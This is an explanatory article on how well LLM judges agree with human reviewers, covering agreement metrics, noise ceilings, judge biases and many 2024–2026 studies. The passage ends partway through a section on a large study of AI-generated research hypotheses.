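# How weak agreement between model judges and human reviewers limits automated evaluation

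## What model judges do and how their agreement with people is measured

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares outputs in place of a human reviewer, a practice researchers often call "LLM-as-a-judge". Most of the outputs come from other language models and include chat answers, summaries, code, and, more recently, research ideas and whole papers. A developer writes a prompt containing the task, the output and usually some criteria, and the judge replies with a grade or a choice. Developers average these replies over hundreds of outputs to get a benchmark score or a leaderboard rank, and some also train new models on the replies.

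All of this assumes that the judge's grades track the grades people would have given. Researchers check the assumption by having people grade some of the same outputs, and those human labels, ratings or preferences form the human reference. "Agreement" with that reference can mean any of half a dozen numbers, and one judge can look excellent on the first and useless on the second. (The phrase "feedback friction" belongs to a different finding, for which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, coined it in June 2025: models fail to take up feedback fully, even when it is nearly perfect.)

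### Scoring one output or comparing two

Judges work in two formats, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment and pairwise comparison. In direct assessment, also called pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single response an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it picks between two responses to the same instruction. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematics solutions, developers use pairwise judging mainly to collect preferences. Pointwise scoring matters more when the grade must be meaningful on its own, as when a student gets partial credit against a rubric.

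Within each format there are many ways to ask. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, prompted ten language models in four ways:

- for a number from 0 to 100;
- for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
- for a yes or no to the question whether the response was good, with the score taken from the probability that the model put on "yes";
- for a preference between the response and a fixed one from an older model, GPT-4-0314.

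The choice among these four mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The number and the label worked best. The comparison did worse for every model except GPT-4o, although many papers recommend comparisons over absolute scores. A judge can also be inconsistent across formats, scoring one answer higher but choosing the other in a comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between the formats as a separate test of a judge.

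The order of the two responses can also sway a pairwise judge, so evaluators usually ask for a verdict in each order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) did this with five judges. If both verdicts picked the same system, that system won; otherwise they recorded a tie. The two verdicts were consistent on 79% to 89% of pairs, depending on the judge. Some of the inconsistency is run-to-run variation, since most of the judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical prompts.

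Developers accept these quirks because judges are cheap. Han and Kim collected 50,000 verdicts for their main results and report that all their judging cost about $157. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts would cost about $81,981 and take 100 days. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also attributes the use of judges to their speed and price, and cites an early result from the MT-Bench chat benchmark that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

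### Agreement on verdicts

That 80% is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is the easiest measure to explain, but it can be very misleading when most items fall into one category.

If human reviewers call 90 of 100 answers good and 10 bad, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time. Its verdicts give the developer no information about the answers, because it would pass any answer regardless of content.

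Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The judge passes 100% of answers and the reviewers pass 90%, so by chance they would both say "good" 1.00 × 0.90 = 90% of the time and both say "bad" 0 × 0.10 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement (c) is therefore 0.90, the same as observed agreement (p), so kappa is 0.

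Splitting the judge's errors by type leads to the same conclusion. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that the judge passes, here 90 of 90. Specificity is the share of truly bad items that it fails, here 0 of 10. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so J = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which means the judge's verdicts carry no information about whether an item is good or bad.

Another judge, which does tell good from bad, passes 81 of the 90 good answers and fails 9 of the 10 bad ones. Its percent agreement is also 90%.

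| Judge and answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything; 90 good, 10 bad | 90% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 81 good, fails 9 bad; 90 good, 10 bad | 90% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Same error rates; 50 good, 50 bad | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The last two rows describe the same judge, with the same error rates, on two sets of answers. Kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.80 because the second set is balanced. A kappa measured on one dataset therefore does not apply to another with a different share of good answers, although J still applies if the error rates stay the same.

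Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) base their case for J on this point in *Balanced Accuracy*. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is J on a different scale. In one of their examples, two judges look for policy violations among 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. The second catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49. Percent agreement is nevertheless higher for the second judge, at 90% compared with 85%, because most of the responses are harmless.

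They also show what J does to a comparison between two models. If a share x of a model's answers is truly good, the judge will pass

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Subtract this expression for one model from the same expression for another and the constants drop out. The measured difference is J times the true difference. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 that looks at one model with 60% good answers and another with 70% will report 58% and 66%, so a ten-point gap has become an eight-point gap. (Formulas that correct a judge's pass rate divide by the same J, which causes trouble when J is small.)

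Collot and colleagues support this with 100,000 simulated choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation favors J more than practice would, because each simulated judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, as the J-times-the-difference rule requires. A judge that passes one model's bad answers more often than another's can shrink, inflate or reverse the measured gap between them.

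Collot and colleagues also treat the human labels as the truth, which is why they dismiss kappa as measuring only consistency between raters. That may be fair for safety violations with careful labels. But when the reference is one reviewer's opinion of a research proposal, consistency between raters is most of what anyone can measure, and kappa at least puts judge-human agreement on the same scale as agreement between humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this comparison on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the 54 judges matched or slightly exceeded it.

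### Correlation and the order of a pair

When judges and people score on a scale, researchers can measure their agreement with correlation. Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the judge's scores, plotted against the human scores, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both sets of scores put the items in the same order, even if the relation between them is curved.

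Correlation coefficients don't detect a constant offset. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the reviewers did correlates with them perfectly but never gives the same score. In practice, judges do give higher scores than people do. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge's average exceeded the human average by 0.33 points on outputs written with GPT models and by 0.15 on outputs written with Claude models.

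Most readers have little feel for what an r of 0.35 is worth. A more concrete question is how often the judge puts two randomly drawn outputs in the same order as the human scores do. The route to an answer runs through a third coefficient, Kendall's tau, which is the probability that the two raters order a random pair the same way minus the probability that they order it in opposite ways. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, tau has an exact relation to r, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists among well-known results:

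tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

Without ties the two probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of the same order is (1 + tau)/2, or

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.35 this gives about 61%. A coin gives 50%.

| Pearson's r | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Chance of ordering a random pair as the human scores do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
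| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

Even at a correlation of r = 0.70, which most papers would call strong agreement, a model judge ranks one pair in four in the opposite order from human reviewers.

These percentages are approximations for real judges, whose scores cluster on a few whole numbers and produce many ties. They also apply to pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. A judge will do worse at choosing between two finalists, because they are closer in quality.

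The spread of quality in the pool also affects r. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge and sixteen experts agreed that nearly all the advice was highly actionable. Their scores hardly varied, so the correlation on actionability was not statistically significant. Correlations rise when researchers pick a sample that covers the full range of scores. Because a correlation depends on the items as well as the judge, comparing correlations across studies with different items is risky.

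### Single outputs and whole systems

The measures so far describe item-level agreement, which is agreement on single outputs. Most people who run a judge want to know which of several systems is better, so they average the judge's scores over many outputs from each system and rank the systems by those averages. Agreement between this ranking and the human reviewers' ranking is called system-level agreement, and it can be much higher or much lower than item-level agreement.

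A judge that is unreliable at the item level can still rank systems reliably if its errors are random and its scores are averaged over many answers. Suppose reviewers would give every answer from system A a 6.0 and every answer from system B a 6.5, and a judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. When the judge scores one answer from each system, it puts B ahead only 57% of the time. Averaging the scores of 400 answers from each system reduces the standard deviation of the error in each mean to 2/√400 = 0.1 points, and B then comes out ahead in more than 99.9% of repetitions.

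If the same judge also adds 0.8 points to every answer from A, perhaps because A writes longer answers, A's expected score becomes 6.8, against 6.5 for B. Averaging over 400 answers then makes the wrong ranking look more certain, because it reduces the random error as before but leaves the 0.8 points in place. The judge ranks A first about 98% of the time, compared with 54% when it scores a single answer from each system.

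The effect of a judge's bias depends on which answers it applies to. Had the judge added 0.8 points to both systems, their scores would have been too high but their ranking would have stayed the same. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, shows roughly this pattern among its judges. Stricter judges lowered the average scores and pass rates but kept the twelve systems in the same order. A developer could still use such scores to rank systems, but not to decide whether a system passes.

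Gera and colleagues measured system-level agreement directly. They had 48 judges rate the responses of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The judges were the ten language models in their four formats, plus eight reward models, which are networks trained to output a quality score. They then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best judges reached a Kendall's tau of about 0.8 with the human ranking. Judges that did better on an item-level benchmark did not reliably rank systems better, but the prompts differed somewhat between the two tests, which may explain part of the mismatch.

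Han and Kim's study gives the cleaner comparison because its human votes concern the same answers that the judges saw. They took 4,000 Arena votes covering nine systems. Item-level kappa was low for all five judges, from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. The judges varied widely in how closely their rankings of the systems matched the human ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, each reached a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, meaning that they each reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with kappas of 0.20 and 0.22, each reversed 6. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and reversed 15.

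More verdicts helped the judges that already agreed well with voters. On the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite found the favourite with 25 verdicts on all but one pair, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Luna never settled on the voters' favourite on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. It scored Anthropic's systems about 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. This matches the second half of the toy example, with Anthropic's systems in place of system A. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so the result may reflect that setting more than the model.

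### Noise in the human reference

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, which limits how closely a model judge can agree with them. Reliability measures how consistent their scores are. It is the share of variance in human scores that reflects a stable quality of the item rather than rater noise.

The standard model, which Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, set out in an appendix, splits each rating in two. Reviewer j gives item i the score t(i) + e(i,j). Here t is the value on which a very large group of reviewers would settle, and e is the individual reviewer's noise, with mean zero and no connection to anyone else's. The reliability of a single reviewer's score is then

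R₁ = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

Two reviewers have only t in common, so their covariance is var(t), and their correlation with each other is exactly R₁. Averaging k reviewers divides the noise variance by k, which gives the mean score a reliability of

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Now bring in a judge whose scores have no connection to the reviewers' noise. Its covariance with the mean human score is the same as its covariance with t. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

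correlation with the human mean = correlation with t × √R_k

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, so the measured correlation cannot exceed √R_k. That limit is the noise ceiling.

If two reviewers correlate at 0.40, the ceiling against one reviewer is √0.40 = 0.63. By the conversion above, a flawless judge would agree with that reviewer on which of two random items ranks higher only about 72% of the time. The mean of three reviewers has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, which raises the ceiling to 0.82, and with ten reviewers the ceiling is 0.93. Dividing a judge's measured correlation by the ceiling gives its correlation with the underlying value, so a measured 0.50 implies 0.79 if the reference was one reviewer and 0.61 if it was the mean of three. Readers can't tell which of these a reported 0.50 reflects unless they also know the number of reviewers and their reliability.

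Reliabilities near 0.40 are not unusual. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found 0.49 to 0.55 for single ratings of how well a response interpreted a passage. In *SCRIBE* (2026), the mean of eight raters had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84, which limits a judge's correlation with that mean to a ceiling between 0.85 and 0.92.

A judge can correlate more strongly with the consensus of several raters than the raters correlate with each other. The correlation between two humans is therefore not a ceiling, though it is often treated as one. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* makes this mistake, arguing that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. But it compares raters with each other one at a time, and compares the judge with the consensus of three. If reviewers correlate with each other at 0.40, a perfect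 judge would correlate with that consensus at 0.82, more than double the supposed limit. The same mismatch makes judges look better relative to humans than they are. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* reports that its judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of sixteen experts, well above the typical correlation between two experts. Any one of those experts would also have agreed better with the average of the other fifteen than with a single colleague.

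A fair test of a model judge compares its agreement with the human consensus to that of a single human rater, measured against the average of the other raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) has unusually good data for this comparison, because about 80 trained raters all scored the same 140 recordings of people speaking English as a second language. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, while one rater correlated at 0.62 with the consensus, close to what the statistical model predicts. The mean of all 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, which limits the correlation a scorer could be expected to reach with it to about 0.99. Uehara's automatic scorer, which combines speech-timing measurements with a language model's grade, reached 0.82, higher than 81% of the individual raters but well below that limit.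 The paper is a single-author preprint from a company that works in the field, but the rater statistics do not depend on how good its scorer is.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the group average better than 29 of 36 individual participants did, and about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants. Averaging more participants raised their correlation substantially. Averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little, as one would expect if most of the judge's error is the same on every run.

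The ceiling's weak point is the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. If all the reviewers favor long answers, that bias becomes part of t. Measured reliability rises, and a judge with the same bias gets credit for it. The ceiling limits how well a judge can reproduce the reviewers' average opinion, but it does not measure whether that opinion is right.

Computing it also requires at least two ratings per item, and the Arena data have only one vote per battle. Han and Kim looked at battles where three of their judges each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Perhaps the judges share a bias, or perhaps most other users would have voted differently in many of those battles. Han and Kim lean somewhat towards the second explanation, because the three judges shared only one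 wrong conclusion across the 23 clear pairs of systems, where single-vote noise averages out. With one vote per battle, they could not settle the question or work out how high a kappa any judge could have reached.

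## Chat answers and everyday writing tasks

Most of the confidence in model judges goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The questions cover writing, roleplay, math, coding and four other categories. One task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, once with the answers in each order.

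### Where the 80% figure comes from

Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 85% of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures are much lower when ties count. The ranges in this table cover the two turns of the conversation.

| Votes included | GPT-4 and one expert | Two experts | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides picked a winner | 85% | 81–82% | 50% |
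| All votes, including ties | 66% | 63–67% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie if GPT-4 picked different winners in the two orders. The 85% agreement figure therefore also excludes the comparisons where GPT-4 contradicted itself, and in total it excludes about 35% of all comparisons. With random guessing as the chance level, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, and 66% to 0.49.

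Leaving out ties raises measured agreement most for unreliable judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Claude-v1 agreed with voters 84% of the time when ties were excluded, almost as often as GPT-4 at 87%. With ties included, the figures were 53% and 64%. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 kept its verdict only 24% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, and it usually chose whichever came first. Scoring such reversals as ties and then excluding them removes most of the evidence that a judge is responding to the order.

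GPT-4's higher agreement rate than the experts' 81% doesn't mean that it judged better than they did. If two experts agree on 81% of votes, a judge that always sided with the majority of experts would agree with any single expert between 81% and 89% of the time, because only that expert's individual noise would cause disagreements. GPT-4's rate is in the middle of that range. When Zheng and colleagues showed the experts GPT-4's reasoning on votes where they had disagreed with it, the experts were willing to change their choice 34% of the time.

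The abstract's claim that strong judges reach "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans" became the standard justification for using a model judge, for chat and many other tasks. *RouterWorld* (2026), a paper about routing queries to different models, cites it to support a judge that mostly checks answers against multiple-choice and numeric keys. That judge had a kappa of 0.835 with the consensus of six experts on 150 items, which is better evidence for it than any result about chat preferences could be.

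### Wider tests

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on over 70,000 items from 20 datasets that already had human labels. They gave the models the original annotators' instructions when these were available. They measured agreement using kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Among the six models that nearly always gave a usable answer, GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.50, and tied for the highest average kappa, at 0.28.

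The variation in agreement between tasks matters more than the averages. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on a test of which answer follows an instruction. On the quality of generated recipes, it reached a correlation of 0.78, while a single human rater correlated at 0.65 with the human consensus. On ratings of how safe a conversation was, its kappa was about −0.2. Agreement on safety and medical questions was low partly because models declined to judge, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. But refusals are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o scored only 0.26 on the quality of chat replies in the Topical Chat dataset, where a single rater reached 0.56.

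All the models agreed with people more about human-written text than about text from other models. This is a problem because model judges are mainly used to grade other models' output. Asking the judge to reason step by step didn't reliably improve agreement.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges do better on at least some tasks. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) has a rare comparison of two judges on the same task, assessing suggestions for improving a website. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48 with the majority of human experts, and GPT-5.5, which came out during the project, had 0.591. Pairs of experts averaged 0.724.

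Human preferences between chat answers have proved harder to match. In Han and Kim's tests on Arena votes, the 2026 judges had kappas of at most 0.30 with single voters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests judges on pairs of chat answers that contain advertising, where the verdict can be the first answer, the second, or a tie. The best of eight judges without special training were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which matched the human verdict 48% and 50% of the time in their respective tests. The comparable figure on MT-Bench is 66%. Noise in the human votes can't explain all of the shortfall, because Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, beat a majority vote of the eight judges after training on human preferences.

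Agreement is even lower on short everyday writing. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, three volunteers rated outreach messages that participants had written with a chatbot's help. The volunteers' ratings correlated at 0.28 with each other, and the model judge's correlated at 0.17 with their average. A perfect judge would have reached about 0.73 by the noise-ceiling formula, despite the volunteers' disagreement. The judge did about as poorly on invented acronyms (0.16, with a ceiling of 0.68) but much better on generated images (0.58, with a ceiling of 0.81).

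In creative writing, agreement between model judges and human readers depends heavily on the quality being rated. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Kendall's tau between a model judge and human readers on eleven qualities of stories by human authors. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, meaning the judge and the readers ordered roughly two in three pairs the same way. For surprise, it was 0.01. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better on a simpler creative task, rating people's ideas for unusual uses of objects. Its ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.64 with the mean of two raters, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84.

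On some subjective tasks, too, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge from the Llama 3 family to label whether a chatbot stood by its claim after a user objected. The judge had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert, compared with 0.54 between two experts. The judge in *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, had a kappa of 0.63 with human annotators, compared with 0.56 between annotators. But those annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their own labels, which probably pulled them towards its verdicts.

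### Repeatable verdicts and agreement between judges

Checking a model judge against itself or against other model judges doesn't show whether people would agree with it, though it is cheaper than collecting human labels.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small open-weight judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama-3-8B, the more repeatable of the two, also scored 23 points too high on average, compared with 10 for Qwen2.5-7B. (A judge that gave every answer a 70 would be perfectly repeatable.)

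Noise in the human scores can't explain the gap, since the nine annotators' scores correlated at 0.967 with each other. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers, and Tiwari doesn't describe who the annotators were. All the answers came from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so perhaps most were obviously bad or obviously fine, which would make the judges' low correlations look even worse. Both judges are small models from 2024, though, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current models.

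Larger commercial models aren't always repeatable either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times, on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median question had a rate of 4% to 6%, but about a quarter of questions had rates above 20%. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, so judges should be steadier on pairs with an obvious winner. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so the flips include order bias as well as randomness.

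A developer can reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts by repeating the comparison and taking the majority. Eleven runs were enough, on average, for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. But repetition only identifies a judge's usual verdict, and the two judges' usual verdicts matched on just 76% of questions (kappa 0.51). Yagubyan collected no human labels, so it is unclear which judge was closer to human opinion when they differed.

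High percent agreement between judges can mean little. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, yet their kappa was 0.453. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed how well AI agents used software tools. They agreed with one another 79.1% of the time when the prompt included a reference answer, and 92.6% when it did not. The paper attributes the increase to the judges' verdicts clustering without the reference, and warns against reading it as real consensus.

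*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agreement among judges can substitute for agreement with people. The study covered 42 judges on questions and answers in Indian languages. For 1,182 of the items, it had ratings from three people each, so it could compare five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) with individual people. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with the people.

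A rough calculation shows how much of the judges' consensus reflects human opinion. Suppose that a fraction A of the variance in each judge's scores follows the quality on which human raters agree, that a fraction B follows some other taste the judges share, and that the rest is independent noise. Then

judge–judge correlation = A + B

judge–human correlation = √(A × human–human correlation)

The second line gives A = (judge–human)² / (human–human). For linguistic acceptability, A is 0.207² / 0.357 = 0.12, compared with a judge–judge correlation of 0.356. So only about a third of what the judges have in common is also common to the human raters.

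| Criterion | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Share of judges' consensus that follows the human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 34% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 45% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 70% |

The last column is approximate because it treats five different judges as interchangeable. The pattern was stronger on a separate set of medical questions, where judges choosing the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Averaging more judges reduces their independent noise but not B.

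### Tasks with a checkable criterion

Task quality, the bottom row of the table, was the only criterion that raters could verify, because it depended on whether an answer met explicit constraints. The items, judges and human raters were the same for all three criteria. The judges reached 88% of the human–human correlation on task quality, compared with 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations.

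Other recent papers report high agreement on similar tasks. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to decide whether an AI agent had met each item on a rubric. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark answers to factual questions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had several model judges apply rubrics to legal research and compared their judgments with the majority view of a group of experts. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-235B to check whether web-browsing agents had seen evidence for their answers.

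| Study | Judge | Percent agreement with people | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SkillForgeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| Nam and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | 91% | 0.86 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | not given | 0.73 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | GPT-5.4 | not given | 0.72 |

Some of these strong results carry through to the final scores. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four models in the same order as the human annotators did, and it overestimated the share of complete answers by only 1.4 percentage points on average. It overrated its own answers the most, by 2.0 points, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

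Much of the credit belongs to the annotators who wrote the criteria. For each of Nam and colleagues' 220 tasks, they listed what an agent must see on the website before it can justify an answer, such as the price and warranty terms of a protection plan. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, the lists were equivalent for 48. The judge then only had to compare a list with a record, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer is good.

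A checkable criterion helps only if the judge can check it. In *EVIDENT*, the judge first turns the screenshots into a text record of what was visible, then judges from that record. It agreed with people on 89% to 97% of cases with this method, depending on how long the agent had worked, but on only 58% to 72% when it judged from the images. Math answers are easy to check, yet in Tiwari's study Llama-3-8B's scores on them had almost no correlation with human scores (0.026), while the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.506.

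Many older judges did poorly even on simple checks. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used trivia questions with reference answers, on which human annotators agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time. Of the thirteen model judges tested, only GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed very closely with people. The best of these still scored 8 points below the humans on a 100-point version of Scott's pi, an agreement measure related to kappa.

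A judge can agree closely with human reviewers on single items and still make a systematic error in the total. *Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4 as its judge over the slightly higher-scoring Gemini partly for this reason. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 items for each one it wrongly passed, while the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three. The benchmark gives credit only when an answer passes every item on its rubric, so a low rate of wrong fails per item becomes a much higher rate per answer. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of items, independently, a perfect answer graded on ten items gets full marks only about 60% of the time.

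### Quality gaps and noisy references

Agreement also depends on how much the compared items differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Random error alone would produce this pattern. In the earlier example of systems A and B, the noisy judge picked the better of two answers 57% of the time when they differed by half a point. That figure would rise to 76% for a 2-point difference and 96% for a 5-point difference.

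The 85% agreement rate therefore partly reflects the choice of the six models in the test, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. A developer comparing two versions of one model is working near the low end of agreement, where the rate was about 70% even in 2023.

Agreement can depend as much on the human reviewers as on the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies with several language models and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient. In the seven studies where human coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the human coders' average was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. A low score on tasks like these is weak evidence against the judge, because another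 person would have scored no better.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show how much the choice of raters can change the measured agreement between models and humans. They had 17 open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had already rated. They estimated each summary's quality once from all the models' ratings and once from all the human ratings, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. Dropping the ten smallest models raised the correlation to 0.41, and dropping the crowd workers as well raised it to 0.69.

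This seems to contradict Bavaresco and colleagues, who found that models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. But their expert and non-expert ratings mostly came from different datasets, while Cong and colleagues compared the two groups on the same summaries. The crowd workers may have rated less consistently than the experts, or valued different things in a summary.

The model judges and the humans also had trouble with different cases. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each summary deviated from what its overall quality and each rater's strictness would predict. Across 6,400 ratings, each covering one aspect of one summary, the human and model deviations had a rank correlation of 0.09. Model ratings deviated most on factual consistency with the source article, while human ratings deviated most on coherence. A developer who sends a person only the cases on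 which the model judges disagree will therefore miss many of the cases that people find hard.

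## Research ideas rated by 6,749 scientists

Research ideas have no rubric a judge can check, because nobody knows yet whether an idea is true, and whether it is new depends on what the reader already knows. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest test of AI-generated research ideas with working scientists. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints, then checked how closely model judges matched those ratings.

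### How the study worked

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 empirical preprints posted after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science and mathematics, because many of its papers don't test hypotheses in the classical sense and because common training datasets already include its full texts.

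For each paper, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the background, the puzzle it addressed, and the authors' hypotheses. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay group loans more reliably than individual loans, and the authors' hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another. Twenty-six language models then generated their own hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone.

A puzzle can give away the answer ("does A increase B?"), so a model could just repeat the authors' hypothesis. To screen for this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 author hypotheses in 20 ways each. They then found the textual similarity threshold that caught 95% of the rephrasings, which was 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical. They discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence whose similarity to the authors' hypothesis exceeded that threshold. This catches a restated hypothesis,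 though probably not one hinted at across several sentences.

They also searched a sample of Dolma, a public training dataset, for paragraphs from 8,000 of the papers and found no real matches. The sample was only about 0.3% of Dolma, so the search could easily have missed a modest overlap.

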